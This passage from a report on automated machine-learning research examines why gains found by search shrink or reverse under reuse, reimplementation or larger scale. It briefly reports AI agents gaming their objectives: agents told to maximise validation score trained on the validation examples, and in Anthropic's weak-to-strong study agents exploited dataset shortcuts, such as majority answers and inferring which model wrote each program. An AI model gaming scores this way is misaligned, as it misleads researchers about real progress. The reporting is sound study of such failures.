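The bound grows slowly with *M*, so a search can use a fair amount of feedback before its scores become unreliable. Bertran and colleagues consider an agent that may submit 50 models and is told only whether each one beat the best so far. With 5,000 validation examples, the first model's score is accurate to within 2.4 percentage points. By the seventh improvement, the margin is 4.7 points, because about 14 million sequences of answers could have led to it. An agent that sees precise scores can learn much more per query, so the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

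Sun and colleagues turned the same principle into REUSE, a rule for accepting changes. The system that proposes changes receives only the identity of the winning candidate, if any, not the scores. REUSE uses only the examples on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds, and tests whether the new version wins more of these than chance would explain. It requires stronger evidence as the search goes on, to account for every history of decisions that could have led to the current candidate.

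The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows as the search continues. Suppose a search uses 10,000 examples and eight candidates per round, allows a 5% chance of any false acceptance across all rounds, and compares versions that disagree on a tenth of the examples. By Sun and colleagues' formulas, the smallest detectable improvement is about 1.2 percentage points in the first round and about 3.1 points in round 100, after five accepted changes.

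In a test of the REUSE acceptance rule, a small language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds at a time. With the other acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements, while REUSE accepted no false ones. But the final programs it produced were only about as accurate as those from the best alternatives, so the false acceptances seem to have done little lasting harm there. They matter more to someone who reads the list of accepted changes to learn which ideas work.

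### What agents lose by choosing their own winner

Such errors lower agents' results on MLE-bench, which sets them tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and scores the submission they choose on hidden test data. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared the submissions that agents chose by validation score with the ones that did best on the test. Choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

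Much of that apparent overfitting came from unreliable measurement. In a follow-up, *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) first let agents split the data and report their own scores, as earlier systems had. Some solutions scored well because of a lucky split, and occasionally a bug produced a perfect score. The researchers then fixed one split for all candidates, hid its labels and did the scoring outside the agents' control. After 24 hours, the agents' average percentile on the human leaderboards was 71.8 with this protocol and 56.8 without it. After 72 hours, the averages were 76.0 and 56.3.

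The researchers also held back a second set of examples that the search did not use. Choosing the final submission on this unseen set made almost no difference, though it should have worked much better if the agents had overfitted to the search examples. The chosen submissions still remained about four percentile points behind the best ones available.

More recent agents still lose performance when they choose which attempt to submit. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave an agent 24 hours to make a series of independent attempts and submit the one with the highest validation score. The submitted attempt scored 6.8 percentile points below the agent's best one. The gap was only 1.9 points when the agent worked in one long session, presumably because it kept using the same validation code, which made its scores easier to compare.

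On a smaller set of tasks, running three such sessions in parallel raised the best available submission from the 69.3rd percentile to the 71.8th. The submission the agents chose rose only from the 66.5th to the 67.8th, which is well within the uncertainty. No selection method could fully close the gaps between the best available and chosen submissions, because test scores partly reflect luck, which benefits the submission that turns out best.

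### When someone programs the idea again

So far the program has stayed the same, but the winning score comes from only one of the possible programs that could implement the idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain remains when a language model writes the program again from the same description. They collected 3,048 attempts to implement ideas on 31 tabular classification tasks, in which a program sorts the rows of a table into categories. The baseline was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

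The main comparison covers 18 of these tasks, with four ideas each:

- stop training early
- drop uninformative columns
- transform the columns so that they are uncorrelated
- switch to a different kind of classifier

For each idea, language models wrote five programs for the selection stage and twelve new ones for comparison. Some worked under a tight limit on model calls and repairs ("Bounded"), and others in a freer session where they could read and edit files ("Agentic"). The researchers chose the idea whose five programs had the best average score and kept the best of those five programs. They fixed both choices before opening the final test results.

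| Average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Bounded | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used for selection | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Selected program, on the final test data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on the final test data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first drop combines selection luck with a change in the data, since the final programs also trained on more examples. The second drop is 0.38 points for Bounded (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 for Agentic (0.05 to 1.12). Luck on the selection data can't explain it, because both rows use the same final test. The selected program was better than the typical program for its idea, and someone who takes the idea without reusing the code loses most or much of that advantage.

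Small coding decisions can have large effects. One program trained a support-vector classifier but stopped it after 300 iterations, before it had converged. It classified 169 of 988 hand-gesture examples correctly, or 17%, compared with 68% for the baseline. Rerunning programs with new seeds rarely reveals such differences. Between 69% and 83% of the programs, depending on the group, had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds.

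Judging an idea by its best program also favours ideas whose results vary a lot. Suppose one idea is worth 0.5 points on average, and its programs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Another is worth nothing on average, but its programs' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The best of five programs will average about 0.7 points for the first idea and 1.2 for the second, so the second idea usually wins.

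The study's own evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. It ran four primary tests of whether averaging several programs leads to better choices of idea than using one program or the best of several. None showed a clear difference (p was at least 0.56 after correction for multiple tests), possibly because the choices were often easy. Every selection rule found the best idea on seven of the 18 Bounded tasks and ten of the Agentic ones. Averaging could help more in a search with hundreds of similar ideas near the top.

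The difference between selected and new programs was a secondary result, though the researchers had planned to measure it before seeing the final outcomes. It depends heavily on a few tasks, and the median difference across tasks was only 0.03 points for Bounded and 0.02 for Agentic. The averages count failed programs as a 10% loss of accuracy relative to the baseline. When Ning and colleagues included only working programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, the Agentic difference fell to 0.33 points, and removing one task reduced it to 0.01. The main experiments used one family of coding models and small tables, so the effect could be larger or smaller in neural-network training.

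The study suggests that a fixed budget is better spent on writing new programs than on rerunning existing ones with another seed. Writing and checking a new program took 2.6 to 3.7 times as long as running an existing one with another seed. In a model fitted to the results, a second seed was worthwhile only if a new program took at least 9.5 to 13 times as long. Neural networks often vary more between seeds, which would make repeated runs more worthwhile.

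### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Machine-learning researchers have broken the textbook rule against reusing test sets for years, with less damage than theory allows. As Bertran and colleagues recount, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections. Accuracy dropped noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public leaderboards with final results on separate data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

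One explanation is that different models make similar predictions, so their scores tend to rise and fall together when the examples change. Another is that successful recipes are mostly short lists of familiar choices, which can encode few details about a particular test set.

Bertran and colleagues tested the second explanation on research agents built on Claude Opus. On eight datasets covering images, text and tables, the agents tried up to several hundred changes and saw only the scores. Their validation results stayed close to their results on unseen data throughout. The researchers then had the best recipes condensed into descriptions of at most 32 tokens and gave each one to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

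This is encouraging for ideas as well as programs, because the new agents wrote their own code. But the 5% standard is loose, since it allows a model with 90% accuracy to lose 4.5 points, about ten times the average difference Ning and colleagues found between selected and new programs. Both results can be true if a short description preserves most of a model's performance but not the last half-point that decided the contest.

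The agents behaved differently when they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on unseen data, often because they had trained on the validation examples. New agents working from a short description couldn't reproduce those gains. Checking for this failure identified all 38 cases and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

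An automated search should therefore hold up about as well as the old benchmarks if it gives the agent only scores, uses thousands of validation examples and looks for gains well above the noise. Testing more ideas adds only modestly to the risk, since going from 500 worthless ideas to 10,000 raises the best score expected by luck from about 3.0 to 3.9 standard deviations. The best score is more likely to overstate the idea when the validation set is small, when the agent can read it, or when the search is choosing between nearly equal recipes, as it often is once the easy improvements are gone.

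Human research also has a filter that an automated loop may lack. Other groups try published methods in their own code and on their own problems, and methods that worked only by luck tend to drop out of use. The ImageNet retest used new photographs collected in the same way as the old ones, so a method that relies on a shortcut found throughout a dataset could pass that kind of retest and still fail on a different task.

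## Why gains at small scale can shrink or reverse at large scale

A gain that holds up with new seeds, fresh test data and new code can still shrink or reverse in a bigger training run.

### Loss curves that cross

A language model's loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers spend more compute on training. Researchers often approximate the curve with a power law:

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

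Here *C* is the compute in multiples of the small run. The factor *a* is the loss at *C* = 1, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly extra compute lowers it. If the baseline's loss in the small run is set to 1, a realistic baseline curve is *C*^(−0.050).

Suppose a search tests two ideas, and neither score contains any luck:

fast starter: 0.97 × *C*^(−0.045)

slow starter: 1.03 × *C*^(−0.055)

| Compute (*C*) | Fast starter's loss against the baseline | Slow starter's loss against the baseline |
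|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% lower | 3.0% higher |
| 10 | 1.9% lower | 1.8% higher |
| 100 | 0.7% lower | 0.7% higher |
| 1,000 | 0.4% higher | 0.5% lower |
| 25 million | 5.6% higher | 5.4% lower |

The fast starter loses its lead at about 440 times the small run's compute, where *C*^0.005 = 1 ÷ 0.97. The slow starter overtakes the baseline at about 370 times the small run's compute.

Selecting ideas by an effectiveness reward measured in the small run means accepting the fast starter and rejecting the slow starter. Both decisions are wrong for a run a thousand times larger, and repeating the small run would lead to the same decisions. An idea with the curve 0.97 × *C*^(−0.050) would keep its 3% lead at every size, but in the small run it would score exactly the same as the fast starter.

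A laboratory that wrongly selects a method because it starts fast will learn of the mistake when the method fails in a larger run. If it wrongly rejects a method that starts slowly, the mistake is harder to discover, because the laboratory has no reason to run that method again.

Differences of a few percent matter because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in compute. Likewise, the fast starter's 3% lead in the small run is worth 1.8 times the compute. In a run 25 million times as large, which is at the low end of the gap between the Stanford experiments and a frontier run, the fast starter would need about three times the baseline's compute to reach the same loss,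 and the slow starter would need about a third of the baseline's compute. Real losses also approach a floor that training can't remove, which moves the crossing points but doesn't rule them out.

### Optimizers whose lead faded

Optimizers give the best-documented example of a shrinking gain. AdamW, the usual choice for training language models, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at a time. It averages recent gradients (which measure how the loss changes with each weight) into a matrix. That matrix can be factored into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ lists its strength in each of several independent directions. Muon drops Σ and uses *UV*ᵀ as its update, which gives every direction the same strength and keeps a few strong ones from dominating.

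Several papers had claimed that new optimizers train language models twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that part of the claimed advantage came from a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters.

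For a fair comparison, the researchers tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. They did this for small models and then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for the largest one. Against the tuned baseline, the best speed-up was 1.4 times on the 130-million-parameter model and only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. On ten benchmarks, the largest Muon model averaged 66.98 and the AdamW model 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon's loss, which is lower than AdamW's at smaller sizes, would be slightly higher at 7 billion parameters.

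The best optimizer also changed with the amount of data. Muon did best with up to four times the standard amount of about 20 tokens per parameter, but two related optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at eight times the standard amount. The loss curves of different optimizers also crossed late in training as the learning rate came down, so a search that stops unpromising runs early to save compute could discard the eventual winner.

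### Settings that fit one size

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model shapes and reached a different conclusion. They suspected that the optimizers had kept their advantage and that researchers had carried the wrong settings over to the larger models.

When a layer gets wider, each of its outputs adds up more inputs, so the same change to every weight moves the output further. A good scaling rule adjusts the learning rate so that one step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For AdamW, the learning rate should therefore scale as 1 ÷ width. Muon's update has a fixed strength, so for a square matrix its learning rate should stay the same. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon makes the steps too small as the model gets wider. Weight decay needs its own rule, and Qiu and colleagues found that scaling it as 1 ÷ width worked well for every optimizer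 they tried.

With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo (an older optimizer of the same family) stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Muon's learning rate and weight decay were instead lowered together in proportion to 1 ÷ width, which suits AdamW, its speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. Doubling or halving the recommended settings on the larger models brought no improvement, so the rules seem close to optimal at these sizes.

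The two studies disagree about whether Muon is 1.1 or 1.4 times as fast at nearly the same model size. A likely reason is that Wen and colleagues readjusted only Muon's learning rate for larger models, because their small-scale tests had shown no need to change its other settings. Qiu and colleagues found that readjusting weight decay matters just as much. If that explains the gap, the small-scale results were correct about Muon's advantage but not about which settings need to change with model size. The studies also used different data and batch sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

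In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small training runs to derive an influential rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The rule gave too little to data, partly because the runs were small and all used the same warm-up length. The 2022 Chinchilla study corrected it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that with a typical 2023 budget, the correction had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much compute. At the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the two rules gave nearly the same results.

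An automated search at a single scale can find values, such as a warm-up of 173 steps, but it can't find how those values should change with scale. Researchers at least know how to apply an idea to a longer run when it is stated relative to the run's length ("average the weights over the last tenth of training") rather than as a fixed value ("use a decay of 0.999").

### When the clock picks the winner

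A limit on training time can also reverse a gain, because a method that learns more from each batch may take longer to process it. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares AdamW and Muon from identical starting weights on two language models and two image classifiers. With equal data, Muon won every main comparison and had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. When the two had equal training time instead, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language. The reference version of Muon spent more than half of the training time computing its updates.

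A rough count of operations shows how this cost depends on scale. For a *d* × *d* weight matrix, training on a batch of *B* tokens takes about 6*Bd*² operations. Muon approximates *UV*ᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, each taking about 6*d*³ operations:

Muon's extra work ÷ ordinary training work = 30*d*³ ÷ 6*Bd*² = 5*d* ÷ *B*

The optimizer's extra work is about 60% of the ordinary work with a width of 512 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, but less than 1% with a width of 7,000 and a batch of 4 million tokens. Researchers who run a short test with small batches could therefore reject an optimizer because of extra work that would be negligible in a large run.

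In practice, the overhead doesn't always disappear. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests diffusion transformers, networks that generate data by gradually removing noise. Muon kept its advantage per training step from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but the time spent on its updates cancelled out some or all of that advantage. The overhead depends partly on engineering. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced it to under 10% per step, so better code can reverse the result of a timed test without any change to the idea.

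Time limits also favor changes that speed up early progress, such as halving the batch size in the five-minute runs described earlier. Karpathy's nanochat, a public program for training small chat models, has a leaderboard on which a full run took nearly three hours in February 2026. An update that included raising the batch size to a million tokens cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. The two projects differ in other ways, so run length may not be the only reason their batch sizes changed in opposite directions.

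A search can also reject a good idea because it tests the idea with only one setting. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon did 13.66% worse on the benchmark's summary of validation performance with a setting chosen at random from a fixed list than with the best setting on that list. AdamW did 7.52% worse. An unfamiliar method is at a disadvantage in such a test because researchers have had years to find good defaults for the familiar one.

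### Problems that only small models have

Some changes help because they relieve a shortage that larger models don't have. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* first improved an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of pictures. It then moved to a version with 22 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Three of its earlier conclusions reversed:

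| Change, with effect in accuracy points | 5.8M model, CIFAR-10 | 22M model, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Add mixup (blend pairs of training images and their labels) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Add label smoothing (train for slightly less than full confidence) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Remove drop-path (stop skipping layers at random during training) | +0.46 | −0.60 |

Mixup, label smoothing and drop-path all make training harder so that a network can't just memorise its examples. A small network may already struggle to fit the data, and these techniques then make fitting harder still. A larger network is more likely to memorise, so it has more to gain from them. If this explanation is right, the first phase produced two false rejections and one false discovery.

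But the experiment can't show that size was the cause, because the dataset changed too. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per category, which makes a network of any size more likely to memorise them. The results also come from a single research run, and some of the effects are tiny, such as a difference of 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images.

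The agent carried its old settings over to the new task and retested them only after a person told it to tune the recipe again. It then needed several experiments to recover. The researchers suggest recording the model and dataset behind every accepted finding, so that the system can identify which findings to recheck when either one changes.

Small models may also lack an ability that an idea depends on. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) observe in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that researchers can't use small models to study an ability that appears only above a certain size. Suppose an idea for the mathematics environment asks the model to check its own answers and learn from the result. If a model with 1.5 billion parameters checks no better than chance, the idea won't improve the score and the search will drop it, even if it would help a larger model a lot. The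 risk is smaller in nanoGPT, because prediction loss usually improves smoothly with size.

### Ranking training data with small models

To choose training data, data teams at companies already train a small model on each candidate recipe and recommend the recipe with the best score. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on 23 recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. Their small models had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and their large ones had up to 1 billion. They tuned the large models separately for each recipe, as a company would before an important run, and used more than 20,000 training runs.

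Rank correlation measures how well the small and large models agree on the order of the recipes. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. With the usual learning rates, the correlation was below 0.75. A team that tried only the small model's few top-ranked recipes on a large model could end up with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would give.

Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, not model size. The researchers trained the same 125-million-parameter model on a well-known dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The original did better at one learning rate, but the version with fewer duplicates did better at a slightly higher one. Using the same learning rate for every dataset, though it looks fair, favours whichever dataset happens to suit that rate.

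The effect of a single training step suggests a remedy. If η is the learning rate, then approximately:

change in validation loss = −η × *alignment* + ½η² × *curvature*

The alignment term measures how much a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation text. The curvature term measures how much the step overshoots. At ordinary learning rates, the curvature term can be large enough to change the order of the recipes. At very low learning rates, the order depends almost entirely on alignment, and ranking by alignment varies less from one model to another.

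Wang and colleagues therefore trained their small models with learning rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, roughly ten to a hundred times lower than usual. The rank correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. A model trained this way learns very little, so its loss is useful only for ranking. The method is also of limited use in a search for general ideas, because it can't test an idea that changes the learning rate, and no one has shown that it ranks optimizers or architectures correctly.

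A smaller test gave a fairly encouraging result without that remedy. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for ways to select examples for fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It then used seven of the resulting datasets, good and bad, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model. The datasets' scores on the two models had a rank correlation of 0.82.

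The correlation depends heavily on two very poor datasets that came last at both sizes, and it would fall to 0.60 without them. The best two datasets swapped places, though at 7 billion parameters they were nearly tied at 51.92 and 51.90. Another dataset was six points behind the leader on the small model but only 0.16 points behind on the large one. The small model's scores were useful for ruling out bad datasets but much less reliable for choosing among good ones, which is necessary once a search has found several.

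### Gains that grow with scale

An idea's advantage can also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it largely replaced after 2017. They trained small versions of both, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss, which both networks reach quickly, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 compute budget gives a gain of several hundred times, but that is a very long extrapolation and depends strongly on the LSTM's scaling exponent.

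By contrast, most of the later improvements to the transformer gave about the same gain as compute increased, at least over the range tested. When the researchers removed the newer activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, the loss curve kept almost the same slope. Automated searches mostly find changes of this kind, so the result gives some reason to expect their gains to hold at larger scale. But each change was worth less than a factor of two, and the gains did not multiply when combined. Multiplying the separate gains of all the changes tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7 times, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times.

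Not everyone agrees that scale matters this much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published language models and found that changes in scaling exponents had contributed almost nothing to progress. But newer models also used more compute, so such data can't easily show whether newer methods help most at large scale or equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues avoided that problem by running controlled experiments, but they could afford only small ones.

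If large gains come mainly from ideas that improve with scale, wrongly rejecting one of those ideas could mean losing a large gain. The transformer was already well ahead in small runs, so a small-scale search would have kept it. An idea with an equally good scaling exponent but worse performance in small runs would have looked like a failure, and Gundlach and colleagues say that such ideas may exist. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough compute to exploit it. A search limited to small runs would find no gain from such an algorithm.

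### Gains that survived

Karpathy's autoresearch is the most direct evidence that changes selected automatically on a small model can also work on a larger one. Over two days, an agent tested about 700 changes to nanochat's training code on a 12-layer model and kept about 20 that lowered the validation loss. Karpathy then applied these changes to a larger model, and its training time fell by 11% (Fortune, 2026). According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), that model had 24 layers and the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

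The agent selected its changes by validation loss, but the larger test measured training time. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 evaluations. The gain therefore carried over to another measure as well as to another size. The changes also improved a program that people had already tuned; the record was 3.04 hours in late January 2026.

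The evidence is limited because the reported gain is for all 20 changes together, and some of them may have had no effect or even done harm. Both models also used the same program and came from the same family. The nanochat guidelines require changes to be principled enough to work at different model depths. Because the project has already selected its code by that rule, gains may carry over unusually easily there.

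The increase in scale was moderate. If the agent ran its 700 trials one after another, each took about four minutes. The larger run took 108 minutes, so on the same hardware it used about 26 times as much compute as each trial.

Muon has been used at a much larger scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K2's developers used it to train the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss, and that DeepSeek-V4 also used Muon. Kimi K2 activates about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a million times as many as one of the Stanford nanoGPT runs.

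Kimi K2 had no matching AdamW run, so its record shows that Muon worked at that size but not how much it gained. Other evidence suggests that one of Muon's advantages grows with scale. Large training runs need big batches, and in the experiments reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), AdamW became unstable as the batches grew. Muon reached a lower loss with larger batches than AdamW did with smaller ones. Qiu and colleagues used small batches, so they regard their speed-up of 1.4 times as a lower bound. These results cast doubt on whether the crossing that Wen and colleagues predicted at 7 billion parameters holds as a general rule, although nobody has repeated their exact comparison at that size.

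### What separates the successes from the failures

The kind of idea doesn't explain the difference by itself, since Muon appears in both groups. Its advantage faded or lasted depending on how researchers adjusted its settings. Settings also mattered for the data recipes, whose ranking became reliable once the learning rate no longer distorted the comparison. So when a gain disappears in a larger run, the idea may be bad or its settings may be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from a single large run.

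Small differences were also more likely to reverse than large ones. Reversals were common among close competitors, such as the image-classifier settings, which differed by less than one accuracy point. The worst fine-tuning datasets stayed at the bottom, and the transformer beat the LSTM at every size tested.

A gain is also easier to trust if its cause should still exist in a larger run. Muon makes better use of each batch, which is valuable at any size. Removing drop-path helps a network that can't yet fit its data, and a smaller batch helps a run that is short of updates, but a larger run may have neither problem. A reward based only on measured effectiveness doesn't distinguish these gains from Muon's.

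All of the controlled comparisons are far smaller than a frontier run. The compute figures below assume that data grows in proportion to model size, except for fine-tuning, where the datasets stayed the same, and autoresearch, which uses the estimate above.

| Comparison | Increase in size | Approximate increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizers, Wen and colleagues | 130M to 1.2B parameters | 85 times |
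| Optimizers, Qiu and colleagues | 190M to 1.4B parameters | 54 times |
| Pretraining data, Wang and colleagues | 125M to 1B parameters | 64 times |
| Fine-tuning data, Wu and colleagues | 1.5B to 7B parameters | 5 times |
| Autoresearch | 12 to 24 layers | 26 times |

Increasing compute 85 times covers only about a quarter of the distance, measured in powers of ten, from a Stanford nanoGPT run to a frontier run. In the example with the crossing curves, all of these tests would have stopped before the fast starter fell behind. However, its lead would have shrunk from 3% to 0.8% in a test at 85 times the compute, which would have been a warning.

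Predictions across a larger gap in scale sometimes succeed. König and colleagues describe a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. The developers were predicting how one recipe would perform as it was scaled up, which is easier than predicting which of two recipes will be better. Several studies that König and colleagues cite found that such predictions failed when the mix of training data changed. Experiments on small models can't show whether a prediction will hold at a larger size, so someone eventually has to do the larger run.

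## Ideas that work only on one dataset, model or scoring rule

An idea can fail to transfer even between training runs of the same size. A search keeps any idea that raises the score, but the idea may work only with one dataset, model or scoring program.

Suppose the task is to train a model to judge whether answers to mathematics problems are correct. One idea puts more weight on training examples that the model already judges confidently, which should help wherever its confident judgements are usually right. Another accepts the most common answer to each problem, which works only if the dataset contains several answers per problem and the most common one tends to be right. An agent might also exploit a flaw in the scoring program that reveals the labels. All three could receive equally high rewards for effectiveness.

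These ideas would differ greatly in how well they work elsewhere. The confidence idea depends on a property of the model, which a researcher can check for before using the idea on a new problem. Counting answers exploits how the dataset was assembled, so it helps only on datasets assembled similarly. The flaw in the scorer has nothing to do with judging mathematics and is useless to anyone with a different scorer.

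### Nine agents and a weak teacher

All of these turned up in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (not the Wen and Qiu of the optimizer studies) gave Claude-based agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

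The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the accuracy the same model reaches when trained on the correct labels. PGR is 0 if the student is only as accurate as its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it is less accurate than the teacher.

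The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (0.5 billion parameters) and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), searched on a dataset of chat preferences, where the model predicts which of two replies people preferred. Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. Each also received a different vague suggestion of where to start, because without one the agents soon settled on similar ideas.

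Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were 60% accurate and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Some of the agents' advantage may come from selection. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set effectively became a validation set. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily explain the last few hundredths.

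### From chat to mathematics and code

The researchers then applied two of the agents' ideas to two datasets that the agents had not used in this search. On one dataset, the model judges whether answers to mathematics problems are correct, and on the other, it judges whether programs are correct. The researchers could retune an idea's hyperparameters for the new data but could not add or remove parts of the method.

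According to Anthropic's news post about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea transferred well, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double the human baseline. The second idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

The second idea failed on code because it relies heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, the judgements the model makes before any training on the task. These were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Nobody could have learned of this dependence from the idea's score on chat, where the strong model's initial judgements were good enough.

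The result of 0.94 is good evidence that an idea selected only by its score on one dataset can work on another, since an idea developed on chat preferences is very unlikely to have been built around a quirk of the mathematics data. But the test covers only two ideas, and it is unclear how the researchers picked them. The news post calls them the two highest-performing methods, while the technical post calls them representative. The teacher and student also stayed the same, so the test doesn't show whether the ideas would work with other models.

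### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, using a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The two posts differ on which idea the researchers tested in production. The news post calls it the agents' most effective method. The technical post calls it one of the top-performing methods, based on expectation–maximisation (EM), with a PGR of 0.78. The technical post is more specific, so it is probably right. If so, neither post reports a production test of the idea that scored 0.97.

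The EM method tries to work out which of the teacher's labels are wrong. It asks the strong model, before any training, which of two replies is better, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly the model leans towards one reply. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example. Then it combines the two sources by Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, suppose that the teacher prefers reply A, that it is right with probability *r* on examples of this kind, and that the strong model gives A a probability *p* of being better:

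probability that A is better = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*))

The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. The method then uses the trained student to help repeat the estimate, for two rounds in all.

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model gives A a 10% chance, the formula gives 14%, and the method in effect reverses the teacher's label. If the strong model instead gives A a 50% chance, the formula gives 60%, which is the teacher's own reliability, so the method adds nothing to what the teacher already provided.

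Sonnet 4 seems to be close to the second case. The base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly and that the method has no fundamental flaw. They asked the model for a single-token choice between A and B, without letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to the full replies. Doing either might produce stronger preferences.

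If that explanation is right, the idea failed on Sonnet 4 for much the same reason the other idea failed on code. Both ideas need a strong model whose initial predictions are informative and easy to extract. But the Sonnet 4 test changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so a single null result can't confirm this. The technical post's wider conclusion is that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the data and models they were found on, and that they transfer only if the new setting has the same structure.

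### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution tests

The researchers searched on chat alone because, on the other two datasets, the agents had found ways to score well without learning from the weak teacher or using the strong model's knowledge.

In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and it told the strong model to always choose that answer. For the code dataset, the researchers used programs from several language models so that no single model's style would give the labels away. They also balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, which kept difficulty from revealing the labels. An agent still found a shortcut by sorting the programs by which model had probably written them and working out which groups contained more correct ones.

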